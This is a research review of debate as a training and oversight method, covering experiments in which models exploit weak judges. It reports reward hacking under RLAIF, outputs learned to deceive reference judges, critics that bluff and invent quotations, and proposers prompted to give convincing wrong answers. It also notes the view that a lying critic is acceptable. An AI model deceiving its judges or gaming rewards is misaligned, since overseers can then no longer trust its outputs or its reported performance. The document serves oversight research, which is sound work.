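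Opposition still matters for retrieval, because an advocate for one answer has no reason to quote the passages that count against it. Many real tasks involve more material than anyone can read, such as a large body of research or a company's records, and a judge would benefit from having two rivals search it for evidence. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for questions too large to show to a person. This approach depends on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Even with verified quotations, 26% of the debates that judges got wrong in their human experiment involved a right answer that was hard to demonstrate by quoting.

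The evidence that debate improved checking is much weaker. Arguments and rebuttals did not help people who already had the story and the excerpts, and in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, rebuttals added at most 2 points for the judge. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the two judges of intermediate strength gained little or nothing. These results come from models now several generations old and do not mean that debate can't improve checking. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues measured gains of up to 16 points on code and puzzles with judges who could see the whole problem. In that year's training runs on mathematics, nothing was hidden from the judge either.

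## Whether the benefit survives when models are trained to win

When the debaters aren't being trained, a flaw in the judge matters only if a debater happens to exploit it. A model in training makes many attempts at each question, and whenever the judge wrongly rewards one, similar attempts become more likely. A flaw that affects few verdicts at the start of training can therefore affect most of them by the end.

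A model judge's test scores reveal little about how well it will work as a source of reward in ordinary training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned small judges to imitate a larger reference model. Some judges reasoned before giving a score and others didn't, but both kinds agreed with the reference about equally well. When models were trained against the judges that didn't reason, their scores from those judges rose while their scores from the reference fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from the reference, but they did so by learning to write outputs that deceived it. The same outputs deceived the judge of a public writing benchmark, where a model with 8 billion parameters outranked several frontier systems. A stronger judge is therefore an unreliable check on training,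 which is why most debate training experiments use tasks with an answer key.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics against seven judges. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge that had scored 97.9% on an accuracy test in all three runs, but exploited a related judge that had scored 93.3% in only one. A weakness mattered if the model often produced outputs that triggered it and the judge often wrongly accepted them. A model this small rarely produces such outputs, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce them more often before the runs began.

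The model exploited its judge in 12 of 21 such runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The training method compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem most honest attempts fail, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one rewarded, and training then reinforces it strongly. If this holds for larger models, training on a judge's verdicts alone becomes less reliable as problems get harder, so debate could help more.

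### A better proposer and a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their own training runs with a concurrent experiment in which both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics. One debater, the proposer, wrote a solution, and the other, the critic, attacked it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. The two baselines were RLVR and a form of consultancy in which the proposer trained on the judge's verdicts with no critic, which amounts to RLAIF.

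Proposer accuracy on new problems rose under every method. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished above consultancy and below RLVR. In a second set of runs, where Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly before training, so a critic had little to add.

The Llama judge, meanwhile, became much less accurate. In the longer version, its accuracy fell steeply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in forceful language. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly. The proposer kept improving because correct solutions were still more likely to win than wrong ones.

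A judge that rejects correct answers can do harm that overall accuracy doesn't show. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before training and that were not in its training questions. It still knew most of them, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". When the model was trained with random rejections that made it abstain equally often overall, it failed to name only about half of the capitals.

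By analogy, a critic that gets correct solutions rejected at random may do limited damage, but one that always succeeds against a particular kind of correct solution could train the proposer to avoid that kind. The mathematics proposers had less incentive to avoid solutions in this way because they received no reward for declining to answer.

Debate's lead over consultancy is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from a single random seed and the experimenters had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. Both judges showed the decline in performance.

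### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Training runs are expensive, and a poor result may reflect the run's settings more than the debate's rules. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used best-of-N to imitate training without changing any model. The team sampled a pool of answers to each question and had the judge score them. It then calculated how often a proposer would be right if it increasingly favoured high-scoring answers.

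Rank the N answers in the pool from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). Draw n of them at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, and keep the best one drawn. The chance of keeping the answer with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The difference is the chance that r is the highest rank drawn. For the top answer in a pool of 50, with 10 draws,

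P(50) = (50/50)¹⁰ − (49/50)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.817 = 0.183

The procedure therefore picks the judge's favourite answer about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw.

| Rank in a pool of 50 | 1 draw | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (highest score) | 2% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 49 | 2% | 15.2% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 2% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 2% | 0.03% | practically zero |

Increasing n approximates stronger training because it makes the proposer more likely to choose answers the judge prefers. This raises accuracy if the judge prefers correct answers. But if the ten highest-scoring answers out of 50 are all wrong, then with n = 10 draws the proposer would choose one of those ten 89% of the time, even if the other 40 were all correct.

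The critic can optimise in the same way, by favouring the critiques that leave the judge least convinced. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 critiques of each answer and, in a longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost about $500 per question, so the experiment covered only 28 questions, a mix of competitive programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and mathematical proofs written in Lean. The team chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main debater, solved more than 5% but at most 60% of the time. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered yes or no without reasoning, and its score for an answer was the probability it gave to "yes".

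With no critic, stronger selection raised the judge's approval on the programming problems but lowered the proposer's accuracy. On the grid puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic countered the overfitting on programming and Lean proofs, where the judge approved fewer answers and the proposer was right more often. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

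Debate also gives the models more text to work with, so Arcadia Alignment ran a control that gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

Optimising the critic made no measurable difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three tasks. The method could easily have missed a small effect, because estimates for stronger selection rely on fewer samples and are noisier. Some individual questions did show clear effects. A more optimised critic helped on five of ten programming problems, because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. It hurt on another problem, because even the best critiques found no such input.

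One published transcript shows how little the judge checked. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from the one sample answer in the problem. A weak critique tested the formula on a star with two arms of length one, accepted its answer of 6, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique used the same star but gave the correct answer as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct answer is 5. This star is a line of three points, so the first step from the middle reaches one end, and reaching the other end takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails but wrong about the number. It still improved the training signal, but a judge that accepts a false counterexample to a bad program might also accept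 one to a good program.

The comparison may also understate the value of critics in general, because the "unoptimised" critic was an average over all 50 critiques of an answer. In a follow-up to the Arcadia Alignment results, averaging many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging one added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. Someone who can get several critiques of each solution may do better to average their effect on the judge than to use only the most damaging one.

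Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so a model can't learn a trick on one question and repeat it on the next. In real training, most judge hacking may spread through this kind of repetition. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the models trained with an answer key did much worse on new problems, but rewards from a judge carried over far better. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A protocol that looks safe under best-of-N could therefore still fail in training.

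### Debate with a frozen Gemini judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test so far of debate against RLAIF. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. They used half of the problems for training and half for testing. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

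Only the RLVR run trained on the correct answers. In the other runs, the researchers used them only to measure accuracy.

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF (judge alone) | 3 | 72.63% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.74% |
| RLVR (answer key) | 1 | 77.30% |

Moving from RLAIF to an answer key would gain 4.67 points, and debate gained 2.11 of them:

share of the gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

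Because the gap is small, this percentage is sensitive to small errors. If debate's true peak were one point lower, it would fall to 24%. The ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself. Under RLAIF, accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The researchers could find the peak only because they had the answers. A developer without an answer key would see a rising reward and have no reason to stop training, so comparing the two peaks gives RLAIF an advantage it would not have in practice. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, so a developer could stop late without losing much.

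The judge's ability to tell right from wrong, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, also declined steadily under RLAIF but held up much longer under debate. Judges under RLAIF became more superficial, and the average length of their visible responses fell from 3,000 words to 500.

A problem from late in the RLAIF training shows that the proposer had learned to present faulty reasoning as sound. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in numerical order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and counted only the possible sets of letters 1 to 7 still on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have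 typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are finished. For each set of k earlier letters still on the pile, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives a total of 704. The proposer surrounded its mistake with assurances that the reasoning was sound, and the judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

Under debate, a critic could interrupt this. In one example, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and answered about 15.86. It had found a condition that every solution must meet and wrongly assumed that meeting it was enough. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that no three positive numbers could produce the case on which this answer depended. The judge agreed and correctly rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97.

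Two simpler alternatives to debate did worse than plain RLAIF. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the one it thought was better. The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse reward hacking later. Debate's advantage therefore doesn't come simply from giving the judge a comparison or a solution that is easier to read.

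Kenton and colleagues also told some proposers to give convincing wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to a similar peak under both RLAIF and debate. It was apparently easier to win by solving the problem than by deceiving the judge. As they note, this is a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that is following a prompt.

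### Why the critic had a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favour long text. It wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

If the critic always wins, the judge rejects every solution, so correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward and the proposer gets no training signal. The critic has an advantage because it replies second and can fit its objection to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any objection. Kenton and colleagues regard some of this advantage as desirable because only the proposer's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, and they consider it acceptable for the critic even to lie if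 the result is a better proposer.

The main runs capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning could be longer. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. It often pointed out real gaps in the solutions, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities in the problems.

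The limits make debate stable on short problems but could make it less useful on long ones. A critic can identify a bad step in a competition problem in 100 words, but it may need far more to explain a subtle flaw in a long proof or a large program. If the limit prevents a full explanation, the judge will miss the error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that finding less restrictive ways to balance the game is essential future work.

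### Why one judge got worse and the other did not

| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, mostly within the proposer's ability | Harder competition problems, with room to improve |
| Limit on critic | 768 tokens per turn | 50 to 150 words |
| Who speaks last | Critic | Critic |
| Training | One seed per protocol | Four pooled debate runs |
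| Proposer accuracy | Above consultancy | Above RLAIF, and lasting |
| Judge | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Remained about as accurate |

Critique length is the best-supported explanation. A limit of 768 tokens allows more than 500 words, several times what the Gemini critic could write. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, their critic came to dominate in much the same way. Having the last word can't explain the difference by itself, because the critic spoke last in both experiments.

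The difficulty of the problems may also have mattered. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen proposer could already solve most of its problems when training began. If a proposer is right 95% of the time, the critic has a real error to expose in only 5% of debates and can win the others only by misleading the judge. If the proposer is right 70% of the time, there is a real error in 30% of debates. Harder problems therefore give the critic more chances to learn that finding real errors wins debates. This would favour debate on harder tasks, as long as the critic can find the errors, but neither experiment varied difficulty to test this.

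The judges differed too. In the Qwen experiment, the stronger judge resisted the critic for longer, and when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, it did worse under debate.

Part of the contrast may come from how the experimenters measured the judge. The Qwen experiment reported plain accuracy, which can fall while the verdicts become more informative. Suppose a proposer is right 90% of the time and the judge begins by accepting everything, so its accuracy is 90%. If the judge later accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 36.5%, but correct solutions now earn six times as much reward as wrong ones on average. The Matthews coefficient would rise from zero to about 0.17. The Qwen judge did reject more correct solutions, but its drop in accuracy doesn't show how much useful signal it had lost.

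The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they don't show how much each difference contributed. It is also unclear why a dominant critic ruined accuracy in the preliminary Gemini runs but not in the Qwen runs. The Llama judge may have kept accepting enough correct solutions to guide the proposer, or the Qwen runs may have been too short for the damage to show.

### Whether the critic needs to learn

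The best-of-N results suggest that a fixed critic is enough, which would make debate training much simpler. But in the Gemini experiment, a fixed critic brought no improvement over RLAIF, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic helps at first and then stops helping. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will lead a model to exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent that source is. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together are such a source, so over a long training run the proposer could learn which errors the critic tends to miss. Best-of-N applies much less optimisation pressure than a full training run, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that an optimised critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one. The evidence on both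 sides is thin, because the best-of-N experiment had 28 questions and Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs with fixed critics.

Training both sides also assumes that both can learn the game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY reading questions. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover divided its claim into subclaims that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou conclude that models can't necessarily learn to follow incentives that are good in theory. However, their prover had very little chance to learn. In the main run, they updated it only once every five rounds, for at most 100 rounds, and it ended almost identical to the starting model.

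## What has been measured as questions get harder or judges weaker

Debate's advantage could grow because questions get harder or because judges get weaker. Most experiments change both, or compare tasks that also differ in ways other than difficulty. A few change only the judge, and their results are more consistent than the results on harder questions.

### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues weakened their Gemini judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. They expected the weaker judge to rely more on the debate, and so to gain more from extra turns, in which the stronger model does the reasoning. They therefore added a version in which the proposer could answer the critic before the judge voted.

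| What the judge read | Normal judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Proposer learned to exploit the judge | Proposer exploited the judge sooner |
| Solution and critique | Judge held up well | Better than the solution alone, but the judge held up much less well than the normal one |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | No better than with the critique alone | Best of the three, with the proposer almost as accurate as under the normal judge with a critique |

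The rebuttal helped only the weakened judge, as the hypothesis predicts. Kenton and colleagues think it added nothing for the normal judge because one critique already kept that judge's verdicts stable. The normal judge's result comes from preliminary runs. The ranking also doesn't show whether the first critique helped the weakened judge more than the normal one.

The weakened judge with a rebuttal started out worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the normal judge with a critique. Both then got worse at about the same rate, and the proposers ended up almost equally accurate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is, although a worse judge slows learning.

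An invented example shows why this could be so. One judge begins training by accepting right answers 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but this gap shrinks by 4 points every 100 steps. Another begins with a gap of 20 points, which shrinks by 1 point every 100 steps. The first judge gives the clearer signal for about 670 steps. By step 1,000 it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and after that it accepts wrong answers more often. The second judge still accepts right answers 10 points more often at step 1,000.

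In another run, Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The judge's verdicts were worse than in an ordinary debate, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. This also suggests that how well the judge performs does not by itself determine the proposer's accuracy.

The debates differed from those the theory describes. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. When it did find a real error, it was usually a copying mistake. In the rebuttals, the proposer used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read, and Kenton and colleagues count this as tentative evidence in favour of longer debates.

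### Other changes of judge

In its best-of-N experiment on the programming problems, Arcadia Alignment instead strengthened the judge by letting it reason before voting and sampling eight votes for each transcript. Proposer accuracy rose noticeably without a critic and barely changed with one, so the critic helped the stronger judge less. Elasky and colleagues found the same pattern when they switched to a stronger judge, which cut debate's gain by three-quarters on identical transcripts. In all three comparisons, the questions stayed the same and some part of the debate helped the weaker judge more.

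This pattern doesn't hold for every weak judge. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, all the judges read debates on questions from the same set of 100. The table lists the judges by their accuracy before they read the debates.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-experts | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |
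| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. If debate always helped weaker judges more, the gains would increase towards the top of the table. The human judges fit that pattern, but Gemma doesn't fit it at all. Human judges who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more than the others, though this difference could be chance.

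One explanation is that debate helps only if the judge has some minimum ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* traces this idea to work by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell in 2019, and warns that a weak model may be so poor at following arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise. The weakened Gemini judge had no time to think, but it was still a fairly capable model. A model with 4 billion parameters may be unable to follow the argument however long it thinks. If so, debate's advantage should grow as judges get weaker, then collapse below a level of ability that researchers would have to find separately for each task.

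### Harder mathematics without a judge

The most often cited evidence that debate helps more on harder questions comes from collaborative debate, where models revise their answers together. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a majority vote over 16 independent answers. Each debate also used 16 answers, for example from eight copies of a model over two rounds. The easier problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and the harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

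| Model | MATH500, vote | MATH500, debate | AIME, vote | AIME, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 ± 0.5 | 59.1 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.5 | 4.4 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 ± 0.2 | 72.0 ± 0.1 | 8.9 ± 2.2 | 10.0 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 ± 0.6 | 80.2 ± 0.6 | 15.6 ± 1.1 | 16.7 ± 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 ± 0.1 | 82.3 ± 0.2 | 20.6 ± 0.6 | 20.0 ± 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
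| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

The figures are percentages for two-round debates between eight copies of a model, with standard errors over three runs. The two GPT models ran only once. On MATH500, debate did no better than the vote for any of the Qwen models. On AIME, it did better for the three smallest models and worse for the rest.

These gains are tiny, about one problem for each of the three small models. The two years of AIME contain 60 problems, so each problem is worth 1.7 points. The standard errors cover variation between runs on these 60 problems but not the larger uncertainty about how the models would do on other problems. Yang and colleagues write that debate doubled the 3B model's AIME score, but in their table it is the 1.5B model's score that doubles, from 2.2% to 4.4%.

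Their explanation is still plausible. On a very hard problem, the right answer may turn up only once in 16 attempts, and a vote will miss it. Models that can read one another's work may recognise the right answer and adopt it. In groups of four where only one model was right at first, the final answer was right 64% of the time.

This explanation applies only weakly to debate with a judge. The models that recognise the right answer are as capable as the one that found it, whereas a weaker judge may not be able to recognise it at all. Voting also fails on hard problems because it discards answers that only a minority gives. A judge who grades one solution at a time doesn't have that weakness, so debate has no such failure to fix. The small models that benefited were also the debaters, whereas judged debate is meant for strong debaters and a weak judge. Making the debaters smaller would narrow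 the gap in ability that it depends on.

### Harder questions with a judge

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing judged debate at several levels of difficulty, although they set out to compare debate with a collaborative method. They used three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and the best models scored about 64% on it in late 2025. Humanity's Last Exam was harder, and frontier models scored roughly 20% to 40% on it.

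In the baseline, the judge read one model's argument for the right answer and a rival model's argument for a wrong one, and neither model had seen the other's argument. The figures below are averages over two pairs of debaters and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Questions | Judge alone | Two separate experts | Debate | Debate's lead over separate experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | +1 point |
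| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | −7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | −17 points |

Debate made no difference to accuracy on the first set and seriously reduced it on the last. A judge guessing at random between the two answers would have been right half the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that on very complex questions, following a long exchange may hurt the judge more than it helps. Judges still scored 21 to 35 points higher with debate than unaided, but much of that gain must come from narrowing four or more options to two.

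This is evidence against the view that debate helps more on harder questions, at least for very weak judges and debaters who can't change sides. The evidence is not strong, because the three sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, and each pair of debaters contributed only 72 to 153 questions per set. The judges found the second and third sets equally hard without debate, so difficulty for the judges can't explain the further drop on Humanity's Last Exam.

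Other experiments with judges found effects in different directions. In the reading experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, debate's lead over two separate consultants was larger on hard questions, but the difference could be due to chance. In the February 2026 experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, judges were less accurate with one-proposer debate than with consultancy at every level of difficulty.

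Arcadia Alignment repeated its experiment on easier questions, a random selection of 30 that the debater solved sometimes but not always. The trends were broadly the same as in the main sample. On grid puzzles, rebuttals helped more with the easier questions, the opposite of what we would expect if debate helped more on harder tasks, but 30 questions are too few to be conclusive.

### When another round helps

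In theory, each further round of debate is useful because it narrows the dispute. Extra rounds have helped in some experiments, made no difference in others, and done harm in others.

| Experiment | Debaters | Task | Added turns | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Trained | Competition mathematics | Rebuttal | Helped |
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | Trained | Competition mathematics | Rebuttal | None |
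| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-N | Programs and grid puzzles | Rebuttal | Helped |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-N | Lean proofs | Rebuttal | Hurt |
| Elasky and colleagues | Untrained | Programs and grid puzzles | Later speeches by both sides | None |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained | Reading, text hidden from judge | Second speech by each side | None |
| Khan and colleagues | Best-of-N | Reading, text hidden from judge | More rounds | None for model judges |

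The critic's behaviour may help explain why rebuttals helped in some experiments and not in others. Arcadia Alignment prompted its critic never to concede, and the critic facing the weakened Gemini judge had learned to bluff. Both critics often attacked correct solutions, so the proposer had false accusations to answer. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, which left less for a rebuttal to correct. Training doesn't explain the differences, since rebuttals helped some trained debaters but not others.

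Arcadia Alignment had also switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so its critics did their thinking in front of the judge. They often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt them. The rebuttal might be less necessary if critics could reason privately first.

A rebuttal also gives a proposer with a wrong answer a second chance to persuade the judge. On the Lean proofs, rebuttals raised the judge's approval of the proposer's solutions and lowered their accuracy. The judge had to predict whether a proof checker would accept each proof, without being able to run the checker, and it probably couldn't tell whether a confident defence was sound. This evidence suggests that a rebuttal helps when the critic makes many false accusations and the judge can check the reply.

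In collaborative debate, extra rounds mostly produce agreement. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 graduate-level science questions, and nearly all the gain in accuracy came by the fourth round. Yang and colleagues fixed the total number of answers at 16 and found that using more rounds and fewer copies of a model lowered accuracy on MATH500 for every model in the table above. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 59.1% with eight copies and two rounds to 51.5% with two copies and eight rounds.

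Discussion among the judges has a similar effect. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous decisions in a six-judge panel from 55% to 95%, and two more rounds brought it to 99%. In the main experiment, which used seven judges, accuracy hardly changed, and every wrong decision became unanimous. About four-fifths of the jump in agreement also appeared when judges reconsidered without seeing the others' verdicts. Growing agreement could therefore be a misleading sign that extra rounds are working.

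### Why there is no clean answer

If a judge already answers 91% of easy questions correctly, debate can add at most 9 percentage points. Its advantage in points can therefore be larger on harder questions even if it removes the same share of errors at every difficulty. Arcadia Alignment had this problem with programming and grid puzzles, where rebuttals raised proposer accuracy so close to its maximum that the experiment couldn't show whether a better critic would help.

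Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect, because hard questions are more likely to have wrong answers on file. If a share e of the verdicts that the key marks as right or wrong are marked the wrong way round, at random, then

measured advantage = (1 − 2e) × true advantage

Debate can seem to help less on harder questions because more verdicts on them are marked wrongly. If debate's true advantage were 10 points on both easy and hard questions, but 2% of verdicts on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones were marked wrongly, the measured advantage would be 9.6 points on easy questions and 6 points on hard ones. Elasky and colleagues looked for hard tasks with automatic checks and found that most benchmarks were either nearly solved or unreliably labelled.

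Very hard questions also make training difficult, because reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, a batch of eight attempts has an 83% chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the problem 2% of the time, the chance is 15%, and the model learns nothing about the right answer from most batches, however good the judge is.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the resulting dilemma in choosing a task. Debate should have an advantage over ordinary human feedback when the models have a large and complicated range of possible answers to explore. Ordinary feedback already works well if the task is too simple, but training never gets started if it is too complex for current models. Debating is also harder than answering, since the models have to attack and defend arguments over several turns, and the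 judge has to weigh them. A task that a model can barely do may therefore be too hard for it to debate.

Kenton and colleagues found a task between these extremes, but they trained on only one mixture of problems, so their result shows debate's advantage at a single level of difficulty. To measure how the advantage changes with difficulty, they would need at least two more mixtures, and one of the obstacles described above would probably return on the easiest and hardest mixtures.

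### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would vary difficulty and the judge independently. Mathematics or programming would be a practical choice, because both have many problems whose answers a computer can check. The researchers would sort the problems into, say, four levels of difficulty using a model that has no other role in the experiment. If they sorted by the debaters' own results, some questions would be classed as hard only because the debaters had been unlucky on them, and the debaters would seem to improve on those questions the next time.

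At each difficulty level, the judges would see equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Otherwise the share of wrong solutions would rise with difficulty, and a critic who always objected would seem to get better. Several judges would assess the same solutions, including one model allowed different amounts of reasoning, as in the weakened-judge runs. Each would judge the solutions on their own, with a second independent defence, with one critique, and with a critique and a rebuttal. The second defence would control for the extra text and computation.

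The researchers would also measure how well the critic and the unaided judge classify the solutions at every level. They could then compare hard and easy questions on which the critic outperforms the judge by the same margin. To test length on its own, they could plant one error in solutions of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, where each step is about equally easy to check. The three views predict different results.

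| View | Harder questions, same critic's lead | Longer solutions with one planted error | Weaker judge, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit grows with complexity | Advantage rises | Advantage rises as the unaided judge falls behind | Advantage rises |
| Complexity defeats debate | Advantage falls | Advantage falls once the critic can't find the error | Advantage falls if honest arguments become too long to trust |
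| Gap between critic and judge decides | No change | Advantage follows the critic's lead | Advantage rises while the judge can still check |

The experiment would have to be much larger than any so far. If debate and the baseline give different verdicts on a quarter of questions, researchers would need about 1,570 questions per level to have an 80% chance of detecting that debate's advantage is 5 points larger at one level than at another. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 390 per level. Jiang and colleagues had at most 153 questions per set for each pair of debaters, and Arcadia Alignment's main sample had 28 in all.

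This stage is affordable. Elasky and colleagues paid $0.49 per puzzle for a full exchange with their Gemini pair, so 6,300 debates across four levels would cost about $3,000 for each judge. Checking the answer key would take more work. The researchers would have to audit a random sample at every level, because correcting the key only where a debate had cast doubt on it would bias the results in favour of debate.

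Debate can label answers well and still fail as a reward, so the researchers would then have to train models, at least on the easiest and hardest levels that leave room for improvement. They would need to run each method several times with a strong judge and several times with a weak one, and compare accuracy at its peak and at the end of training. With two levels, two judges, three methods (judge alone, critique, critique with rebuttal) and three runs of each, they would need 36 training runs, plus a few with the answer key, whereas Kenton and colleagues based their main comparison on eight.

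## Why debate training takes longer than direct preference training

In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, debate needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy than RLAIF, where a single model trained on the same judge's verdicts. RLAIF is only one form of direct preference training, and the experiment did not compare debate with DPO or with training on human preferences. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare debate with either method using the same model, questions and judge.

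*RLAC* (2025) comes closest to a comparison with DPO. One model wrote short biographies, and a critic model flagged one claim in each as wrong. An automatic checker then compared the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earned the reward if the claim was false, and the writer earned it otherwise. *RLAC* trained both models with repeated rounds of DPO, and did the same for a baseline that used scores from a fixed reward model.

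With an 8-billion-parameter writer and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts first fell from 65.3% to 64.1% because the critic had not yet learned to find real mistakes. It then rose to 88.9%, while the baseline ended at 72.3%. This was not debate, since the checker had access to the truth and could not be persuaded, but a debater that learns from an untrained critic could have the same slow start.

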